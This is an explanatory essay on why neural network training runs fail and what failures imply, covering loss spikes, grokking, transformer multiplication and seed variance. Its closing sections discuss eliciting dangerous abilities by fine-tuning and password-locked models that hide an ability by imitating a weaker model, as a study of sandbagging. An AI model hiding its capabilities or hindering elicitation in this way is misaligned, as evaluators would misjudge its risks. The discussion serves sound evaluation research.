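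The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, needed 40 rollbacks. At one point its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from a checkpoint some 50 steps earlier. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four steps. The run got past this point only after going back to step 196,000, about 3,500 steps earlier. If the replays used the same text in the same order, as seems likely, the network must already have been in a vulnerable state at the later checkpoint. The length of the gradient rose noticeably only in the last ten steps before a spike, too late to be a useful warning.

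Some spikes do come from the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with abnormally little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout the context. It also describes regular downward spikes, 16 in each phase of training. These came from duplicate texts, which the team's sorting had put at the same place in each of 16 portions of the data. The team left the duplicates in because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult.

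The Ling team skips the update when a spike begins, but returns the text to the training data for a later batch, which makes sense if the same text is harmless later in training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the team's report, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can push test results close to random guessing.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a network vulnerable to loss spikes. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists proposed causes that include abnormal gradients in the embedding layer, very long contexts, and weights of very uneven size. Another possibility is the "catapult", in which steps too long for the curvature throw the weights out of a steep valley and into a flatter one. In a two-weight example from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*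 (2026), the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is just low enough for the learning rate. Whether the spikes in large runs are catapults is an open problem, according to the paper.

### A trillion-parameter run without spikes

Even very large models can be trained without loss spikes. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without one, and attributes this to a change to the optimiser.

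The Kimi K2 team wanted to use Muon because it needed less data than AdamW in their tests. But attention logits grew out of control more often with Muon. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest logit quickly passed 1,000. The usual remedy, qk-layernorm, didn't suit Kimi K2's attention layers because they never compute the full keys during inference.

The team's alternative, QK-Clip, acts directly on the weights. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own queries and keys. If the largest logit in a head exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce that head's queries and keys after the update. For example, if the largest logit is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which reduces the logit to 100. It leaves the other heads unchanged. During the full run, the largest logit rose to 100 and stayed there at first, but had fallen to a normal range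 after about 30% of the training, without any change to the limit.

The published loss curve is unsmoothed and shows no spikes, although it omits the very beginning of training. The case that QK-Clip prevented spikes is good but indirect. A proper test would have required a second trillion-parameter run without QK-Clip, which would have cost as much as the first, so the evidence that Muon needed the clip comes from the smaller trial.

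### Rounding errors that show up late

Some runs look normal for most of their length and then get steadily worse. Chen and colleagues call these failures "time-bomb spikes" and trace them to the network's last layer. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called an output logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

During training with Adam, the average token score tends to drift, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately and the changes for different tokens no longer cancel. With exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

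Computers, however, usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, which store large values coarsely. In the common bfloat16 format, the storable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 1.5, which makes the second about 1.65 times as likely as the first. If both scores drift up by 299, they should become 300 and 300.5, but the computer stores both as 300, and the tokens become equally likely.

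Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model with 28 million parameters at different precisions. The run with the lowest precision in the last layer failed first, and a run with mixed precision failed later. A run with 32-bit numbers in that layer stayed stable, although the scores still grew. Training only the last layer with a form of SGD instead of AdamW stopped the growth and prevented the failure.

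Changing only the precision changed the outcome, which is strong evidence about the cause. But Chen and colleagues provoked the failures with high learning rates and very long training, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. They also switched off weight decay, which AdamW normally uses to shrink the weights slightly and which delays such failures. Ordinary large runs may therefore be less likely to fail this way.

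### A software fault that the loss curve hid

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a first-hand account of how the company trains language models, mentions a subtle bug in the code that divided SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, among GPUs. SmolLM3 was eventually trained on 11 trillion tokens (Hugging Face, *SmolLM3*, 2025).

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a run in which the model was doing worse than the team expected after a trillion tokens. The team had used tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weight matrices among several GPUs. Each GPU fills its own part with random starting weights and needs a different seed, but a bug gave them all the same one. The team fixed the code and started again from the beginning. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the abandoned run had used about 1.8 × 10²² operations, which would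 take one chip 17 months at the speed assumed earlier.

Suppose a layer has eight hidden units, split evenly between two GPUs that initialise their weights with the same seed. Each unit on one GPU then starts with the same incoming and outgoing weights as a unit on the other. The two units compute the same value and receive the same gradient, so they remain copies of each other, and the layer in effect has four units instead of eight.

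A network like that can still learn, and its loss still falls. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* explains that SmolLM3 kept improving while the fault limited how good it could become, and that the team noticed only because they carefully compared its progress. A falling loss shows that training is working to some extent, but developers need a reference, such as an earlier model or a prediction from a scaling law, to see that it should have fallen further.

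Other faults are much easier to spot. In the same project, a program supplying the training text built an index that grew with every step. Training slowed visibly, and the team replaced the program.

### The border between settings that work and settings that diverge

Even with correct code and good data, a run can fail because of its hyperparameters. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the border between learning rates that work and those that make training diverge. His network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights, and he trained it on random data, usually for 500 steps. He gave each layer its own learning rate and plotted each combination of the two rates as one pixel, blue if the run converged and red if it diverged. A single map shows nearly 17 million runs.

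When Sohl-Dickstein enlarged part of the border between the two colours, he found smaller red and blue regions woven into each other instead of a smooth line, and more of them each time he looked closer. He doubled the magnification about 50 times, until neighbouring learning rates were too close for the computer's number format to represent separately. Close to the border, two learning rates that agree to ten decimal places can therefore have opposite results.

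Mathematicians describe such a border by its fractal dimension, which measures how quickly the number of small squares needed to cover it grows as the squares shrink. Halving the width of the squares doubles the number needed for a smooth line (dimension 1) and quadruples it for a solid area (dimension 2). One of Sohl-Dickstein's borders, from training with minibatches, has a dimension of 1.55 and needs about 2.9 times as many. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the range over all his experiments as 1.17 to 1.98.

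He compares training to drawing the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal. In both cases a computer applies the same rule repeatedly, and tiny differences can grow with each repetition. The effect doesn't require a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal borders by adding a wave to a simple loss, once the wave was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

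The finding has limited consequences for large models. A run counted as converged if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting loss, so the maps don't show which settings train a network well. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which parts of the border to enlarge, and he points out that other parts are smooth, such as where the first layer's learning rate is close to zero. There, only the output layer learns, so training is ordinary linear regression.

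The fine detail exists only near the border. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like borders for transformers of the type used in language models, but a developer whose learning rate is well below the border won't notice them. Wortsman and colleagues trained transformers successfully over a thousandfold range of learning rates after adding qk-layernorm. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are often close to the border, so it may still matter to developers who want the fastest training.

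### Runs that stop too early

A network can also seem to have failed when it only needs more training. In the best-known example, grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022).

Researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, including, in one experiment, division modulo 97. As a smaller example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The researchers presented the numbers to the network as arbitrary symbols, trained it on half of all the possible questions and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all the training questions correctly. It showed little progress on the test questions for the first 100,000 steps, but after nearly a million it got almost all of them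 right. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network like this had learned. They studied the network mentioned earlier, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which turns numbers into angles on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2, and 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.

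The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines these using the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles. It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

With a single circle of 113 positions, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. On a circle where the step is 40 positions, a neighbour scores −0.61. Adding up the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out.

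Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circles the network used, they could measure how well it did with only the parts of its calculation that used them, and how much worse it did on the training questions without those parts. Both measures changed gradually, starting long before test accuracy rose. The algorithm had been forming while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy rose sharply once weight decay had removed most of the memorised part.

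As in the parity experiments, the network improved steadily while the curve stayed flat. Accuracy can exaggerate such jumps because it counts only the network's top answer. If the probability of the right answer climbs from 1% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%, accuracy doesn't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether something inside the network has changed when a score suddenly jumps. Nanda and colleagues did this, but they could define their measures only after studying a network that had already learned the rule. The measures wouldn't have helped someone deciding whether to continue a first run on an unfamiliar task.

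### Why the rule takes so long to learn

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) observes that this work showed what grokking looks like and what the network ends up learning, but not why the delay is so long. Varma and colleagues offer a well-known explanation based on weight decay. As *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) summarises it, the general solution uses the weights more efficiently than memorisation, so weight decay gradually favours it. The general solution is more efficient because it handles every example with one algorithm, while memorisation needs extra weight for each new example.

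Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes earlier work that produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. On that account, the network first fits its examples with features that hardly change, like the very wide networks in the section on guarantees, and only later starts to learn better features. Grokking occurred only with an intermediate amount of data.

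*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) calculates the grokking delay in a simple setting. The delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, the amount of regularisation (such as weight decay) and the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions. The network may have nearly learned the right pattern and still do badly on new data, because what it has fitted to irrelevant details interferes with its predictions.

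Others describe grokking as a race between memorising and learning the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used measured learning speeds to predict that grokking should stop at a critical value of about 168. But five cases of grokking occurred beyond that limit, at 173, 181 and 191, so the prediction was only roughly right.

The length of the delay depends on how the network is trained, not only on the task. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a method that shortened it more than fiftyfold by amplifying the slowly changing parts of the gradient. Stronger weight decay also reliably shortens it. A run that seems hopeless with one set of hyperparameters might therefore succeed quickly with another.

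Grokking in this form is less likely when developers pretrain a language model, because the model sees most of its text only once and can't memorise all of it before generalising. It is more plausible in fine-tuning, which often repeats a small set of examples many times.

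## What can be inferred from a failed run

Grokking shows that a run may fail only because it stopped too early. A developer has to consider this and several other possible reasons before giving up on a task, because the reason affects what to try next.

### Five conclusions and their tests

| Possible conclusion | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The network can't represent a solution | Try to set the weights by hand | A proof that no weights work |
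| Gradient descent can't reach a solution from this start | Use other seeds, or start close to a known solution | The new start succeeds |
| Gradient descent can't reach a solution with this data or loss | Change the curriculum, the format of the data or the training signal | The same network succeeds |
| The run needs more time | Train for longer | The run eventually succeeds |
| The set-up is faulty | Run the same code on a task with a known result | It does worse than it should |

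If hand-built weights solve a task, the network can represent a solution. For example, it is easy to write down weights that compute a parity, so failures on parity must have another cause. If nobody finds such weights for a task, that is only weak evidence that none exist, because people can miss solutions too.

A second test is to shift the working weights slightly and train from there. If the loss falls back to its old level, the data and loss favour the solution once a run is close to it, and the difficulty is getting there. If training leads away from the solution even with a small learning rate, the loss probably doesn't favour the behaviour we want.

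Training a failed run for longer can show that it needed more time, but can't rule that out, since an even longer run might have worked. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy on a mixture of arithmetic tasks stayed at about 55% from step 10,000 to step 100,000. The researchers then taught the tasks in stages, from single-digit multiplication to long division, and spelled out each division digit by digit. Accuracy reached 56% to 60% within 30,000 steps, a small gain that the 90,000 extra steps of the original training had not produced. The new order didn't help when the worked steps still left the model to estimate large quotients in a single step.

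A test for faults has to be hard enough to reveal them. The software fault in SmolLM3 let the model keep learning, so a very easy task might not have exposed it.

### How far a failure should lower our confidence

Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its goal is reachable, meaning that its method could achieve it if everything worked as intended. Even then, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time because of an unlucky seed or a poor learning rate. If the goal is unreachable, every attempt fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is reachable after one failure is

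(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.42/0.82 ≈ 0.51.

One failure should therefore hardly change the team's mind, but ten independent failures should change it a lot. If the goal were reachable, ten failures would happen with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Replacing 0.7 by 0.028 in the formula gives a probability of about 0.04 that the goal is reachable.

But the attempts may not be independent. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a fault that spoils every attempt, such as a bug in shared code. The probability of ten failures is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 0.22 even if the goal is reachable, so the team should still put the probability that it is reachable at about 0.25.

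| Failed attempts | Chance that the goal is reachable, no shared fault | With a 20% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If the runs may share a fault, further failures can't push the probability that the goal is reachable below 0.23. After ten failures that probability is 0.25, and the probability of a fault has risen from 0.20 to 0.37. Checking for a fault is then more useful than an eleventh attempt. If the check rules one out, the probability that the goal is reachable drops to 0.04 without further training.

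Ten runs with different seeds usually have the same data, loss and architecture, and any of these could make them all fail, even if the code has no bugs.

### Why a transformer failed at multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated a failure of this kind. They trained a small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any working. They trained it on 80,800 problems, with the digits of each number in reverse order so that the units came first, and tested it on 1,000 others.

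With ordinary training on questions and answers, the network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did equally badly.

The researchers then trained the same two-layer network with implicit chain-of-thought. At first, the training text included the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, this would be 48 + 360 = 408. After each pass they removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained, similar to how Tsilivis and colleagues removed hints from their parity task. The trained network answered all the test problems correctly, again without writing any working.

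Working through 78 × 96 shows what ordinary training had missed. The units column gives 8 × 6 = 48, so we write 8 and carry 4. The tens column gives 7 × 6 + 8 × 9 + 4 = 118, so we write 8 and carry 11. The hundreds column gives 7 × 9 + 11 = 74, and the answer is 7,488. With four-digit numbers, a middle column is the sum of up to four products and a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

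The network trained in the ordinary way quickly learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed single digits of a question, this network's middle answer digits didn't respond to all the digits they should depend on, while the successful network's did. The successful network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones needed for each answer digit.

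Bai and colleagues used this finding to design a third kind of training, which needed no written working. The network also had to predict the column total, such as 48, 118 or 74 in the example, while producing each answer digit. The total determines both the digit and the carry. With this addition to the loss, the two-layer network got 99% of the answers right.

Two of the training methods found a solution, so a two-layer network can represent one, and a fault common to all the runs is unlikely. The network might still have succeeded with more training, since some networks grok extremely late, but 47 further passes without any improvement make this less plausible. The best explanation is that the original training signal didn't lead the network to a solution.

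Bai and colleagues say the network is stuck in a local optimum, which goes a little beyond their evidence. They tracked the loss and the length of the gradient for each digit, and neither shows that the loss curves upward in every direction. The run could also have been on a nearly flat stretch, as in the parity experiments. Either way, someone who had seen only the failed runs, including the one with 12 layers, might have concluded that transformers of this size can't multiply four-digit numbers.

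### Other ways to make the same task learnable

Both successful methods gave the network information about the intermediate steps, so they work only if someone already knows how to solve the task. Bai and colleagues conclude that gradient descent with the usual next-token loss doesn't encourage transformers to learn such long-range dependencies. Other experiments suggest that this conclusion is too general.

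Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, changed the format of the text instead. They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit problems, using the ordinary loss and no intermediate steps. With no spaces between the digits, the model got 1% of the answers right. With spaces, three runs with different seeds got 89%, 80% and 78%.

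A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces between digits, that position has to represent one digit while computing the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space provides a position used only to compute the next digit. They found that by the middle layers this position held the carry, or possibly the column total. When they replaced its contents with those from a problem with a different carry, the network usually gave the digit that the new carry implied, at least in some columns.

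They haven't yet tested whether the spaces help for this reason or just because they give the network more positions to compute with. They also ran the format without spaces only once, and their training data contained more problems with many carries than a random sample would. Still, the difference between 1% and 78% or more is large, and the network had no help with the intermediate steps.

The mix of training problems also matters. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports 80.5% accuracy on four-digit multiplication after ordinary training on a mixture of two-, three- and four-digit problems. The same model got none of the five-digit problems right. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) found that models didn't learn multiplication without enough problems with a single-digit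 factor, even when the format was made easier in other ways.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, tried three changes on five-digit multiplication, separately and together: using more layers, reversing the digits of the answer, and adding easy examples in which the second number had only one non-zero digit.

| Changes to a one-layer transformer | Correct answers |
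|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reversed answers | 0% |
| Easy examples | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

The easy examples made the largest difference once the network had more layers, but a researcher who had tried them alone would have seen no benefit and might have given up on them. The tests for the five conclusions can mislead in the same way if they change only one thing at a time.

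In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) rejects the diagnosis of Bai and colleagues. He argues that multiplication has long-range dependencies only because researchers give transformers the numbers written in a line. He arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where long multiplication needs only information from neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned a rule for updating each cell from its neighbours and applied it repeatedly until the grid stopped changing. After training on numbers with up to six binary digits, it multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without a mistake in the test.

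This shows that the difficulty depends on the representation and the architecture, but the comparison is uneven because Wei trained the network on single steps of the correct algorithm, so it didn't have to discover the intermediate steps from final answers. A transformer given the same grid and training also learned the single step perfectly, and failed only when it had to repeat the step on larger grids than it had trained on.

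### Abilities that depend on the seed

Wei also trained smaller versions of his network, each with ten seeds. Nine of the ten runs with 161 parameters learned a rule that worked on longer numbers, but only three of the ten runs with 81 parameters did. The failure rate of this smallest network happens to match the 70% in the Bayes example. A researcher who trained it three times, with different seeds, would have about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

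In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of variation with many more runs. In one experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size of network. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. An average can hide this split, since an average accuracy of 50% may mean that half the runs learned to add longer numbers and the other half didn't.

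The two peaks change how we should interpret sudden jumps in ability. Researchers usually train one model of each size, and sometimes an ability seems to appear abruptly at a particular size. But Zhao and colleagues found that the chance of success often rises gradually with size. A single series of runs jumps when the runs happen to switch from the failing group to the successful group as size increases. With another seed, the same series can improve smoothly.

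A single failed run can give the wrong idea of how large a network has to be. In the addition experiment, runs first succeeded with three-layer networks, but success became the most common result only in deeper ones. In a similar experiment on counting, widening the networks lowered the chance of success over part of the range of widths, although the successful runs kept getting better.

Zhao and colleagues didn't have the compute to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least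 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all the runs reached roughly that level or better. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 10% was enough for all the runs to do this.

The two peaks in this experiment mainly reflect whether a run learned the format of the exam, which is much less than learning the subjects. The peaks also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so they aren't a side effect of counting answers as right or wrong. The loss on the training text had a single peak, so it did not show that the runs had split into two groups.

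In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. One set of six-layer runs used the same mixture of training sentences and, like McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs, differed only in the seed. Most of these runs got all the new test sentences right, but some got all of them wrong.

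### Fine-tuning as a test for dangerous abilities

Developers and outside evaluators test whether a language model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. A model may do badly on such a test because nobody has asked it in the right way. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has observed that models which fail a plain test without tools often succeed when testers try harder to bring out the ability (cited in *Frontier Lag*, 2026). Evaluators therefore also try better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists all three and adds that testers should match the effort a malicious user could make.

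Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the company used reinforcement learning with web browsing, and for cybersecurity it trained the model on hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. This contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

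We can infer from a failed fine-tuning run that a model lacks an ability only if we assume that gradient descent would have found the ability had it been there. The assumption is that if a model already has most of what a task requires, weights that perform the task should lie close to its current weights, and fine-tuning should reach them.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained language models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One model with 7 billion parameters, for example, could program well, but without the password it wrote code like that of a model with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the ability came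 back.

Fine-tuning on good examples usually recovered most of the locked ability. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Much smaller models that had learned the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data.

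These results support the assumption, as does Gan and Isola's evidence that large pretrained models have many useful settings close to their weights. But Greenblatt and colleagues also found cases where fine-tuning recovered much less:

- Examples from a mediocre model brought back only part of the ability, however many there were.
- When the task was to explain errors in code, even good examples left the model well below its performance with the password.
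- Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked but depended on the locked model sometimes getting an answer right. In mathematics, the weak model it imitated was so bad that there was little to reward.

If a model is better at a task than anyone who could write examples for it, evaluators may have only mediocre examples. Reinforcement learning can fail for the same reason it fails on long chains of parities, even if nearby weights would produce correct answers.

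A password lock is also a simple way to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways and be harder to bring out. Their largest models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A capable model might also itself hinder the training, which these locks don't imitate.

Even a completely successful run wouldn't always show that the model already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one, and points out that the two cases can start from the same test score. Eliciting an existing ability may take very little data and computing power, so more people could do it. For an open model, how much data and computing power is needed matters more than whether the model already had the ability.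 A failed attempt by evaluators is reassuring if their data and methods were at least as good as those a malicious user might have, including methods invented after the release.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Evidence from password-locked models fits this. Failed fine-tuning on good examples should considerably lower our estimate of a model's abilities. A failed reinforcement learning run should lower it much less if the model hardly ever produced a correct answer during training.

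### When repeated failure becomes informative

A single genuine success shows that a goal is reachable. In the Bayes example, it would raise the probability from 0.6 to 1, whatever had happened in earlier attempts, while no finite number of failures would lower it to 0. But a network can get a good score without reaching the goal, because the test questions were in its training data or it found a shortcut that works only on the test. And a success in one run out of ten doesn't show that the method is reliable.

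A failure is informative if the attempt would probably have succeeded on a reachable goal. If the chance of failing on a reachable goal were 10% instead of 70%, a single failure would lower the probability that the goal is reachable from 0.6 to 0.13, about as much as six or seven failures in the original example. Researchers can estimate this chance of failure by trying the method on similar goals known to be reachable. For instance, evaluators could hide a known ability behind a password in a copy of the model and see how often their fine-tuning recovers it. This test would underestimate the chance of failure if natural abilities are harder to bring out than password-locked ones.

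Repeated attempts are more informative if they vary the things that might have caused the failure. Running ten seeds tests whether the first start was unlucky, but gives little evidence about whether the data format is at fault. In the multiplication experiments, one change of format helped more than 47 extra passes through the data did. A second team with its own code and training data would also be less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.

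Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment meets most of these conditions. They trained networks to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. Single-layer networks failed with every seed and at every width, although they were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Many deeper networks passed the same test, so the task was learnable and the code worked. The failures are therefore good evidence that one layer isn't enough for this method. They don't show whether the network can't represent the solution or gradient descent can't find it, but hand-built weights could settle that question.
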